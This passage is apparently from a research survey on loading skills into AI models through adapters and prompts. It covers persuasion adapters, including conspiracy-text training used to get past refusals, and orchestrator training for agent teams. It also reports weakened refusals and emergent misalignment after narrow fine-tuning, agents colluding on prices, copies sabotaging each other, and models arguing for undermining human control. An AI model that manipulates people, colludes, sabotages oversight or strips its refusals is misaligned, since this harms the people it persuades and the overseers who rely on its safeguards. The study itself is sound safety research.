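A paragraph of instructions worked about as well as the selector. The researchers gave each model one of eight prompts, with instructions such as to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values, or simply be as persuasive as possible. The best prompt told the model to present facts and evidence that the person was unlikely to know. It added 2.29 points compared with the simplest prompt. A prompt like this could go in a skill document.

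Across the prompts, models were more persuasive when they made more factual claims, and each additional claim in a conversation was associated with a gain of about 0.30 points. The selector added only 1.15 claims per conversation, which at that rate would account for about 0.35 points of its 2.32-point gain. It was probably also choosing better claims, or replies that were more convincing for other reasons.

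The selector made the Llama models slightly less accurate. The share of claims that the researchers' fact-checking system rated as accurate fell by 2.22 percentage points, while fine-tuning raised it by 4.89. So fine-tuning changed the models without making them more persuasive. The fact-based prompt reduced accuracy more for some models. With this prompt, 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% with other prompts.

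False claims don't seem to make these models persuasive. When told to invent evidence, Llama-3.1-405B made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model that supplies as many facts as possible may simply get more of them wrong.

Giving models information about the participant made them only slightly more persuasive. Some models received the person's initial opinion and reasons, and in later experiments also their age, education and politics. This personalisation added 0.43 points on average and never more than one point. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) describes research in which customised messages did no better than a single basic argument. Conversation didn't help in that research either, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation was 41 to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message.

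### Adapters trained to persuade

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, trained LoRA adapters. They started with a version of Llama-3.1-8B already modified to refuse fewer requests, and trained it in three stages. The first stage used text from conspiracy websites, because the model still refused to write persuasive text. The second used pairs of claims and supporting arguments from a persuasion dataset published by Anthropic. The third used preference optimisation, which trained the model to favour whichever of two arguments for the same claim had changed readers' opinions more.

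The researchers divided 835 people in the United States into five groups. Each person read a short text on each of ten issues, such as whether to abolish the penny, and rated their agreement before and after. A model tailored the texts to the reader in every group except the first.

| Source of the text | Participants | Average change in agreement |
|---|---:|---:|
| One neutral sentence | 156 | 0.056 |
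| Model after conspiracy training | 164 | 0.103 |
| Same model after persuasive fine-tuning | 175 | 0.178 |
| Same model after preference optimisation | 176 | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 164 | 0.055 |

Persuasive fine-tuning produced a larger average change than conspiracy training alone, by 0.30 standard deviations (d = 0.30). The typical reader in the fine-tuned group therefore changed more than about 62% of readers in the other group did. Preference optimisation added almost nothing (d = 0.03), perhaps because it used the same dataset as the previous stage.

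The result is hard to interpret because no group of participants received texts from the model as it was before the conspiracy training. That training may have made the model worse at reasoned argument, in which case part of the gain from the second stage was a recovery of lost ability. The standing instructions during training also changed, from asking for an opinion in the first stage to asking for a more persuasive version of the user's text in the second. If the researchers also used each stage's instructions to generate the texts for participants, the instructions may explain some of the difference.

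The GPT-4 group is also a poor basis for comparison. GPT-4's personalised arguments changed opinions no more than a single sentence such as "The penny should stay in circulation." In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, written messages from GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 had effects of 6.1 and 6.9 points. The way Dalmiere and colleagues prompted GPT-4 or measured its effect may have hidden its ability, so their results don't show that an adapter can make a small model more persuasive than a leading one.

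The gain from persuasive fine-tuning was largest among people who initially disagreed and nearly vanished among those who already agreed. But some of the paper's other estimates by starting opinion conflict with its averages. For people with a typical starting opinion, these estimates show GPT-4 to be much more persuasive than the neutral sentence, although opinions in the two groups changed by the same amount on average. The researchers did not register their analysis plan in advance, and they measured opinions only once, right after each text.

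The adapter was also large. At rank 512, it would have about 1.3 billion numbers, about 60 times as many as the household-game adapter, and take up about 2.7 GB. Dalmiere and colleagues did not test whether a smaller adapter would have worked.

### Why fine-tuning helped in one study but not the other

The simplest explanation is that the two studies started with different kinds of model. Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned models that could already hold ordinary conversations, while Dalmiere and colleagues fine-tuned one that had just learned to imitate conspiracy websites. A few thousand good arguments may help the second kind of model much more than the first.

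The training examples also differed. Hackenburg and colleagues chose conversations after which people had changed their minds a lot, but the size of that change depends on the person and the issue as well as on what the model wrote. Many of these conversations may just have involved people who were easy to persuade. Fine-tuning teaches the model to copy everything in them, whether or not it helped. The selector learned from a much larger set that included unsuccessful conversations, so it could learn which replies tended to come before a change of opinion. Dalmiere and colleagues' examples were arguments for claims, which closely matched what their model had to write in the test.

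The two studies also express their results differently. Hackenburg and colleagues' gain from fine-tuning is roughly 0.02 standard deviations, and even the top of their interval is below 0.05. Dalmiere and colleagues averaged each person's answers over ten issues, which reduces random variation and can make the same effect look up to about three times as large in standard deviations. This doesn't explain the whole gap between the two estimates, but with only about 170 people per group, chance could explain much of the rest.

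So neither study rules out a small, effective persuasion adapter. Reinforcement learning based on listeners' reactions might be a more promising way to make one. It requires many conversations, so researchers have mostly used simulated listeners. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), the listener was always Llama-3.1-8B. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026), Liu, Shen and colleagues measured a simulated listener's beliefs after every turn to give the persuading model feedback throughout the conversation. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (2026) leaves tests with real users to future work.

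A model trained to persuade simulated listeners may learn what sways another model, which may not be what sways people. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) proposes checking simulated listeners against how real people's beliefs change during a conversation. Comparing beliefs only at the start and end could miss a simulation that reaches a realistic final opinion through unrealistic changes along the way.

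### Prompted models against expert humans

The strongest evidence that AI can be highly persuasive involves no added training. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) gave the fact-based prompt from the earlier study to models including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants chatted by text with either a model or a human persuader, without being told which.

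In the first two experiments, the models moved opinions by an average of 13.9 points compared with a chat about a non-political topic. Ordinary members of the public moved them by 4.7 points, and the best performers from a persuasion tournament of 1,154 people by 7.2. Fifty-six elite debaters, including four world champions, reached 8.3 points after choosing the issues and spending about eight hours on paid preparation. After two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have written, 43 of the debaters reached 9.7.

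The AI's main advantage was speed. It replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and reply length, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters.

Even a small model can write quickly, but to persuade people it also seems to need relevant facts about whatever issue comes up. Most of these facts would have to come from the base model or a search tool rather than from a persuasion module.

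### Is a persuasion module mainly useful for small models?

The selector's results suggest this, since it helped the Llama models far more than the leading ones. But size may not be the main reason. The selector raised the effect of Llama-3.1-405B by about 2 points, and that of a model a fiftieth of the size by nearly 3. Both models had light conversational training, which Hackenburg and colleagues did themselves on 100,000 general conversations so that they could compare models fairly. An open-weight model with extensive post-training from its developer might gain less from a persuasion module.

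Someone with enough hardware could also run a larger open-weight model instead of using the module. In the same experiment, Llama-3.1-405B with no persuasion training was almost as persuasive as the small model with the selector. A module would appeal most to someone who wants to run many conversations cheaply on private machines, where no company can monitor or refuse them. For that person, whether a model complies with requests to persuade may matter as much as how well it persuades. Dalmiere and colleagues had to deal with refusals before they could train for persuasion.

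The scarcest input for training a persuasive model may be records of real conversations that show how far each person's opinion moved. The UK AI Security Institute, where several of the researchers work, does not release most transcripts from the expert comparison, partly because people could use transcripts labelled with outcomes for this training. Withholding them could slow the spread of persuasive ability more than withholding any single adapter, because developers can reuse the transcripts to train new base models.

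### From survey answers to votes, purchases and manipulation

A shift in average agreement doesn't translate directly into votes, because someone who moves from 20 to 30 out of 100 still disagrees. In the expert comparison, 48% of people who had opposed a position supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a human. The positions were mostly about policy, on which people may hold weaker views than they do about parties or candidates. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes a study of the 2024 US presidential race in which about six minutes with a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris. The study measured stated preferences rather than votes, and it did not load a persuasion module into the chatbot.

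Some experiments have measured behaviour directly. In the last of their four experiments, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and the chance to donate any of it to Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity. The researchers also cite experiments in which AI led people to make purchases and sign petitions.

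However, changing opinions and prompting action may require different methods. According to earlier work that the researchers cite, a conversation's effects on attitudes and on actions can be unrelated, and dense factual argument is less effective at getting people to take political action. An adapter trained to raise survey ratings might therefore do little to increase sales or voter turnout.

The effects also fade. In the 2025 study, 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the expert comparison, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. When the researchers offered participants in the donation experiment another £1 about four and a half months later, the earlier conversation no longer had a detectable effect.

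These figures describe the effect of a single conversation, usually with a stranger who was paid to take part. An assistant or companion that someone talks to every day could return to the same subject many times and learn which arguments work on that person. The experiments did not test this, and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as a question for future research.

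## Can the ability to coordinate with other agents be loaded?

The ability to coordinate with other agents can be partly loaded. Researchers have trained adapters that let copies of one model fill different roles in a team, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI has trained a model to direct up to 100 agents at once. But researchers trained the role adapters with fixed partners, and no study has yet isolated a coordination adapter that works with unfamiliar ones. A team of 1,000 agents has worked together using ordinary programming tools, without a loaded module.

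### What coordination involves

A team of agents has to split a task, assign the parts, keep a shared record of what is known and finished, and combine the results, including any that conflict. Often one lead agent, called an orchestrator, does most of this. In *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of how well models orchestrate, the lead agent plans the work, creates subagents with different roles and tools, coordinates them, and assembles the final answer.

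A good orchestrator also has to know when not to use a team. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026) compared 180 arrangements of agents. Coordination greatly improved performance on tasks that agents could do in parallel, but made it worse on tasks where each step depended on the last.

Coordination is harder to package than a solo skill because the right action depends on the other agents. An agent that waits for its partner to begin does well with a partner that begins promptly, but two such agents would wait forever. Training is harder for the same reason. When a team fails, it is hard to determine which agent was at fault, and a subagent's bad work may go unnoticed if the final answer is correct. If all the agents are learning at once, the behavior of each agent's partners also keeps changing.

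### Training an orchestrator

Moonshot got around these problems by training only the orchestrator. According to its report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the subagents ran on earlier versions of the model with frozen weights. The orchestrator could create subagents and give them tasks, and the training algorithm treated their answers as information from outside, like search results. The reward had three terms:

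reward = λ₁ × (creating subagents) + λ₂ × (share of subtasks finished) + (quality of the final result)

Moonshot included the first term because an orchestrator in training tends to fall back on doing everything itself. On its own, this term would encourage the orchestrator to create many subagents with nothing useful to do, so the second term rewards finished subtasks. Moonshot gradually reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, so by the end of training the reward depended only on the result.

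Moonshot also limited the number of "critical steps" in each attempt. These are the orchestrator's steps plus, at each stage, the steps of the subagent that takes the most. Suppose the orchestrator takes one step and three subagents then take 10, 12 and 30 steps in parallel. The stage counts as 31 critical steps, although the agents took 53 in total. Splitting the longest job evenly between two subagents would cut the count to 16, but adding a subagent without shortening the longest job wouldn't reduce it. The training prompts never told the orchestrator to work in parallel, but many tasks were too big for one agent to finish within the limit.

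| Test | One agent | Orchestrator with subagents |
|---|---:|---:|
| BrowseComp (facts that are hard to find online) | 60.6 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch (collecting many facts) | 72.7 | 79.0 |
| Moonshot's own test of large parallel jobs | 41.6 | 58.3 |

On WideSearch, the team also reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster than one agent. This doesn't mean it used less computation, because critical steps don't count the work other subagents do in parallel with the slowest one.

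A single agent with a method for managing its overfull prompt scored 74.9 on BrowseComp, which narrows the team's lead. Most of the 17.8-point improvement may therefore come from keeping each agent's prompt short. The table also doesn't compare a trained orchestrator with an untrained one, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the training.

Few companies have described this kind of training. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, found only one industrial system, K2.5, whose developer explicitly discloses training the orchestrator by reinforcement learning. The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown describes something related in Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"*. He says that OpenAI now sometimes trains its models among other agents, with tools for messaging each other, and that this was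 very difficult.

Moonshot released its orchestrator as a complete model, so nobody can load the ability separately. An adapter might have room for it, given how little information reinforcement learning supplies per attempt, but the published results don't establish whether it does.

Other researchers freeze the main agent and train its helpers instead. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) describes search subagents that are rewarded when the frozen main model answers correctly using the documents they found. A helper like this is easier to swap in and out than an orchestrator, but it is trained to suit one main model.

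### One adapter for each role

*Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (Mao and Perrault, 2026) reports the clearest experiment with role adapters. Mao and Perrault gave each agent in a team its own LoRA adapter on the same small base model and trained the team on three games. In Cleanup, seven agents share an orchard that grows apples only while the river is clean, but they earn nothing directly for cleaning it. In Overcooked, two cooks make and deliver onion soup. In Harvest, seven agents pick apples from patches that die if every apple is picked. At each decision, a program listed possible actions, such as cleaning a patch of dirt, and carried out the one the agent chose.

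The team played several games per training round, and the algorithm scored each game against the others:

advantage = (team's score − average score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

Every agent received the same advantage, but each adapter learned only from its own agent's choices, so small random differences between agents could grow into separate roles. The table gives average scores over 20 games with Qwen3-4B, from one training run per method.

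| Set-up | Cleanup (apples) | Overcooked (deliveries) | Harvest (apples) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Base model, no adapter | 0.00 | 0.20 | 76.63 |
| One adapter shared by the team | 0.10 | 2.25 | 90.44 |
| One adapter per agent | 93.25 | 6.80 | 95.68 |

In Cleanup, the agents with separate adapters divided up the work without any role labels. Three ate apples, three cleaned the river and one hardly moved. The shared adapter failed because training pushed the same weights towards both cleaning and eating, much as merged adapters can cancel each other's changes. Sharing an adapter did little harm in Harvest, where the agents don't need different roles. Copies can share one module, as Sotala imagined, but when a task needs different roles, some of them may go unfilled.

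Agents can score high without cooperating. In the Overcooked kitchen in the table, one cook did nearly everything while the other chose to wait 72% of the time, and they never handed each other anything. Each could also deliver soup alone. Mao and Perrault then used a kitchen in which neither cook could reach everything needed for a soup. The trained pair averaged 7.57 deliveries there, and either cook alone made none, so this pair had learned to work together.

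However, Mao and Perrault did not pair these cooks with unfamiliar partners. To show that coordination itself is loadable, researchers would have to attach an adapter to one agent, place it with partners that took no part in the adapter's training, and check that the team does better than it would without the adapter. The partners should include other base models and agents with different habits. Without such a test, we can't rule out that a role adapter has only memorised how to work with one team.

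*NeuroMAS* (2026) also gives each position in a team its own adapter and trains all the adapters together. A newly added member starts with an inactive adapter, so it behaves like the base model until it has trained with the others. It learns its role within the team rather than loading it from a finished file.

Separate adapters also increase the computing resources a team needs. *Behavior Quotient Learning for Low-Rank Adaptation of LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a system with several adapters has to manage them while it runs, and proposes training one adapter on varied behaviour instead. *ExRole* (2026) keeps a single adapter but uses different parts of it for different roles. *LRAgent* (2026) keeps the separate adapters and lets agents share some of their stored intermediate results, which saves memory and time.

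### A skill that the whole team can read

In *SkillMem* (Zhu, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026), a team of agents shares one copy of a skill, and each agent uses it differently. The teams include a planner, a critic and a refiner, and the last agent writes the answer. To save time, the others pass on their internal numbers instead of written messages. Each skill is a set of eight lists of 256 numbers, stored outside the model. A small extra network, called the reader, lets each agent draw on the skill according to its role. The researchers trained the lists and the reader to change the model's predictions in the same way as a written version of the skill.

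A skill takes up 9.6 KB in this form, compared with 30.7 MB for a LoRA adapter. The reader adds 34.5 MB, so SkillMem saves no space for a single skill, but 100 skills take up 35.5 MB including the reader, compared with 3.07 GB for 100 adapters. Training ten medical skills took 11.7 minutes, compared with 110 minutes for ten separate adapters. On Qwen3-8B, SkillMem was more accurate than the adapters on four of six tests, by 0.8 to 3.4 percentage points, and slightly less accurate on the other two.

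SkillMem's largest accuracy gains are less impressive when compared with teams that communicate in text. On grade-school maths, SkillMem raised a Qwen3-4B team from 72.4% to 89.9%. But a team without the skill, whose members wrote messages to each other, scored 89.4%, so the skill mostly recovered the accuracy lost by giving up text. On hard science questions, SkillMem beat the text team by 35.6% to 29.9%. With the larger Qwen3-14B, it had no consistent advantage.

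Information about the agent's role helped the smaller model most. Removing this information lowered its average from 75.2% to 67.4%, while shuffling the roles lowered it to 72.4%. Shuffling the roles made almost no difference with Qwen3-8B.

The skills were ways of reasoning, such as checking assumptions, and the researchers fixed the roles and their order in advance. SkillMem therefore shows that a team can share a loaded skill with little overhead, but not that a model can load the ability to organise a team.

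### Coordination through instructions and tools

In November 2026, Anthropic described a team of 1,000 agents, running on an early version of Claude Fable 5.2, that turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. According to the Russian technology site iXBT's article *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026), Anthropic gave the agents 60 statements to prove, background material, a shared database, and Git, which programmers use to combine their work. It made one agent the lead and the other 999 its helpers, but did not tell them how to organise themselves.

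Within ten minutes, the lead had set up five database tables for assigning tasks, publishing plans, exchanging notes, tracking subtasks and recording finished work. It first put 16 or 17 agents on each statement. After about 27 minutes, the team had proved three, so the lead postponed 47 that the helpers considered too hard and moved nearly everyone to the remaining ten. Later, helpers began creating and claiming subtasks without waiting for orders. About 750 of them worked on the hardest statement, which they broke into 2,418 subtasks nested up to ten levels deep.

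The team finished in 28.7 hours. An earlier attempt by dozens of agents using a specialised mathematics platform took 11 days, but the new team had more agents and could reuse 47 smaller results from it. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reports another project in which Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 subagents for eight days to build a prototype operating system.

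Roles can also come from text. In *ArcticSwarm* (2026), a program changes an agent's instructions, tools and access to a shared message board with each new assignment. The same agent can search the web and then review another agent's work, with no change to its weights.

Proofs suit this way of working because the proof checker Lean accepts or rejects each piece, so agents rarely have to argue about whose result is right. Combining results is much harder when nothing can check them. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known to only one agent favoured the right one. Most models chose correctly in 17 to 36% of cases, and the best, Mythos 5, did so in about 85%. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly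 every time.

Better instructions don't always fix poor teamwork. Anthropic also had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a fantasy game, using three kinds of prompt. One told the agents to form teams, another specified the teams' roles, and the third put one agent in charge as CEO. The prompt made little difference, and all the games were bad. The model mattered much more. Groups of the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed hundreds of changes to the code but merged few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts by mostly keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and merged most of its work.

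Although the Fermat team loaded no module, some of its ability to coordinate probably came from the base model's training. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to make a coordination adapter, because training can evidently change how well agents work together. But it also means a module's benefit would depend heavily on the model that loads it.

### Copies with the same habits

Agents that run on the same model tend to make the same choices. When Anthropic started 30 of them at once on a shared project, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. In another test, agents competing for a limited system sent it 2.4 million job requests in one run, and it accepted only 117. A flaw in a popular coordination module could have similar effects, since every agent using it would make the same mistake at about the same time. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because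 they will have different instructions and histories.

Similar agents can also cooperate against other people's interests. Anthropic had three to eight agents act as competing sellers, each told to maximise its own profits. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. Nobody had asked them to collude or loaded a module for it. Training that rewards agents for helping their teammates could make collusion more likely, though the experiment didn't test that.

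Agents running the same model don't always cooperate, either. When Anthropic gave three copies of a model conflicting instructions for the same software, they began sabotaging each other. With Mythos 5, 98% of these conflicts ended in a truce, while with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 most ended by force or not at all.

METR and Redwood Research found that agents have already coordinated without permission and without any special module. Greenblatt (2026) summarises their investigation in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

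Anderson argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that even when individual agents behave safely, a group of them often does not. A developer who tests a coordination module on one agent could therefore miss its most important effects. The tests would need to include many copies running together, as well as outside agents, since an agent trained to trust its teammates may be easier for an outside agent to mislead.

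## What else changes in a model when a skill is loaded?

An adapter trained for one task can change how a model behaves on other tasks. Models have become less likely to refuse harmful requests after training on ordinary instructions, and have suggested crimes after training on bad car-maintenance advice. Detaching the adapter undoes these changes, but someone who tests only the skill may not notice them.

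The side effects arise because a model has no separate set of weights for each behaviour. The same matrices process a maths problem and a request for malware, and an attached adapter adjusts the results for both. A rank-1 adapter, for example, adds a single shift, scaled by how strongly the input matches a learned pattern. If the match is 2 for a typical maths problem and 1 for the malware request, the request gets the same shift at half the strength. Training on maths problems measures errors only on those problems, so it doesn't test whether the shift is harmless for the malware request.

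### Weaker refusals after harmless training

The longest-studied side effect is that a model refuses fewer of the harmful requests it was trained to decline. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on popular datasets with no harmful purpose, including Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions with answers. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 score the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness.

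After one pass of training on Alpaca, the share of answers with the worst score rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo (from about 18 answers to 105) and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. Other harmless datasets had similar effects. Larger changes at each training step, or smaller batches of examples, generally did more damage. Refusals of requests about malware, fraud and political campaigning were among those that weakened most.

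In these tests, Qi and colleagues trained all of Llama-2's weights, but adapters have the same problem. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary LoRA training on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, substantially weakened safety in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though less than training on harmful examples did. People can also remove refusals on purpose. According to Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), this is as easy and cheap with models that companies keep on their own servers but let customers fine-tune as it is with open-weight models.

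It isn't settled why fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget its earlier safety training, or that training for helpfulness may work against caution. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that fine-tuning disrupts a routing mechanism near the model's output that produces refusals. This would explain why refusals are easy to lose and easy to recover, since only the routing mechanism would need repair.

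The apparent size of the problem also depends on how researchers measure it. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) used one automatic judge to count harmful answers and another to count answers that complied with the request. Compliant answers were generally more common than harmful ones, because models often gave safe answers without refusing. A fall in refusals therefore overstates the increase in harmful answers.

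### Keeping refusals while adding a skill

The simplest remedy is to mix examples of refusals into the training data. When Qi and colleagues added 250 safety examples to the Alpaca dataset, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of highly harmful answers fell from 31.8% to 21.8%. Adding more didn't help, since the rate was 22.1% with 1,000 examples. This was still about four times as high as before fine-tuning. They left the question of whether adding safety examples harms the model's other abilities for later work.

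Another option is to restrict what training can change. *RefusalGuard* constrains the update to preserve the internal patterns behind refusals. After maths training, models trained this way were much safer than those trained with ordinary LoRA, and their maths scores were competitive. The loss in maths accuracy was clearer in a harsher test, in which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also trained on harmful data. It scored 63.5% on GSM8K with the constraint and 72.5% with ordinary LoRA.

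A third approach repairs the adapter after training. Ao, Ehsan and Ramchurn (2026), in *S³LoRA*, give each matrix that the adapter changes a score:

score = size of the change × share of it outside the base matrix's main directions × concentration of the adapted weights in a few directions

They then delete the changes to the ten matrices with the highest scores, because they expect large, concentrated changes in unusual directions to be the most likely to cause harm. Llama-2-7B has 128 attention matrices, so this leaves most of the adapter unchanged. The table shows the percentage of answers that counted as unsafe, along with ROUGE, a task score that measures how closely the model's wording matches a reference answer.

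| Task and base model | Unsafe, ordinary adapter | Unsafe, pruned adapter | Task score, ordinary | Task score, pruned |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Summarising dialogues, Gemma-7B | 20.2 | 5.6 | 35.4 | 37.8 |
| Alpaca instructions, Llama-2-7B | 25.3 | 5.1 | 24.7 | 25.3 |
| Planning for agents, Llama-2-7B | 3.1 | 2.1 | 74.3 | 73.2 |

Pruning seems to leave the skill almost intact, but the safety measure is crude. The count relied on stock refusal phrases such as "I cannot" in the first two tasks, and on trigger words such as "password" and "knife" in the planning task, though these words can appear in safe plans. A separate judge, GPT-5, also rated the pruned models as less harmful on all three tasks.

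The planning results are especially hard to interpret. Llama-2 without an adapter produced unsafe plans 3.7% of the time, slightly more often than with the ordinary adapter, so there was no sign that training had made it less safe. Deleting the adapter's changes to five randomly chosen matrices gave a lower harmfulness score than any version of the scoring method. The scoring formula may therefore matter less than removing part of the adapter.

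Unlike the other remedies, pruning needs only the adapter and the base model's weights, so someone who downloads an adapter could prune it without the training data. Pruning won't work if the adapter's maker has merged the adapter into the model and shared only the merged model.

### Bad advice in one subject, harmful answers in others

In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to answer coding requests with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They named this effect emergent misalignment.

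Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result and found that it isn't specific to code. They trained each copy of GPT-4o on 6,000 wrong answers about a single subject, such as health, law or car maintenance. They then asked 44 unrelated questions and looked for answers that showed an intent to harm or control people, or that promoted illegal or unethical acts. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

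Models trained on correct answers in the same subjects did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning alone was not the cause. A version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training became about as misaligned, so the effect did not depend on undoing that training. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones, which makes the problem harder to catch by skimming the training data.

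*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models on 168 prompts outside their training subjects. The model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the one trained on finance 34.5%, and the one trained on sports 27.3%.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues showed in 2025 that a rank-1 adapter on a single weight matrix can be enough to produce the effect. Such an adapter on one of Qwen3-8B's feed-forward matrices would have 16,384 numbers and take up about 33 KB. Wang and colleagues report that, in the same work, a model with 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining 99% coherent. Because its answers are coherent, such a model would seem to work normally.

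A skill's training data can cause misalignment even if only part of it is wrong. In Wang and colleagues' mixed datasets, misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health answers were subtly wrong. With code, it appeared only when three quarters of the examples were insecure. Careful adapter makers can probably keep bad data below these levels, but automatically collected data may exceed them.

Emergent misalignment can also occur without a loss of refusals. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tested their misaligned models on a standard set of harmful requests and saw no strong effect. The models instead gave harmful answers to harmless questions. A developer who tests an adapter only with harmful requests could therefore miss the problem.

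### Why a narrow lesson spreads

Wang and colleagues explain this as the model learning to play a character. The text it was first trained on includes many kinds of speaker, some of them malicious. Training on bad medical advice can either teach the model thousands of specific errors or strengthen its tendency to write like someone who gives bad advice. Both reduce the training error, but strengthening the tendency affects answers on every subject.

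Researchers broke down GPT-4o's internal activity into about 2.1 million features, each a direction in the lists of numbers that pass through the model, and looked for features that became more active after training on wrong answers. One responded strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding this "toxic persona" feature to the original GPT-4o's internal activity made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed the bad behaviour. This kind of intervention is called steering.

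*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering a model with a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text connected to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

This explanation fits the evidence that small adapters mostly bring out what a model already has. A rank-1 adapter has little capacity to encode a theory of evil, but enough to strengthen an existing character. Evidence from reinforcement learning also supports this explanation. OpenAI's o3-mini became misaligned when a grader rewarded wrong answers, although a reward carries far less information than a written example. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that a model's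 internal activity before the narrow training could predict which questions it would later answer badly.

If this is right, the effect should be easy to reverse, and Wang and colleagues found that it was. After they retrained the insecure-code model on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each, only 0.1% of its answers counted as misaligned. Retraining on correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% misaligned. But the model retrained on health advice was more likely to keep writing insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Retraining on another subject may suppress the broad effect while preserving more of the behavior originally trained, which would be useful if that behavior were a skill worth keeping.

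Rao and colleagues are more sceptical about quick repairs. They trained adapters for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to repair the model and protect it from the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid repair largely disappeared, and a repaired model could become misaligned again. Anyone who repairs an adapter this way should test it on answers of different lengths and styles.

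Checking the model's internal features may give an earlier warning. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the ordinary misalignment score was still zero. The same feature was more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, which scored zero for broad misalignment but had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. Many useful skills come from reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic tests, so developers are more likely to teach a model to cheat by accident than to accidentally train it on thousands of wrong answers.

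### Persuasion without instructions

An adapter that makes a model more persuasive may also make it try to persuade people when nobody has asked it to. Chang, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Persuasion*, trained a rank-32 adapter for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 1,000 arguments about harmless topics, leaving out any that were deliberately deceptive. They tested the model on 600 claims. Each prompt mentioned one claim without telling the model to argue for it, and a simulated user expressed doubt. An AI judge decided whether the model's first reply tried to persuade the user that the claim was true.

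For comparison, the researchers trained another adapter on stereotypically evil answers. The table shows how often, in per cent, each version of the model tried to persuade.

| Type of claim | No adapter | Harmless arguments | Evil answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmless facts | 91 | 93 | 6 |
| Harmless opinions | 59 | 72 | 29 |
| Controversial issues | 78 | 77 | 30 |
| Conspiracy theories | 23 | 59 | 70 |
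| Undermining human control | 25 | 33 | 59 |
| Plainly harmful acts | 0 | 4 | 82 |

The harmless arguments had their largest effect on conspiracy theories, which the model argued for more than twice as often as before. It also began to defend a few plainly harmful acts. In one case, the simulated user condemned kidnapping and torture, and the model replied that extreme measures might sometimes be necessary.

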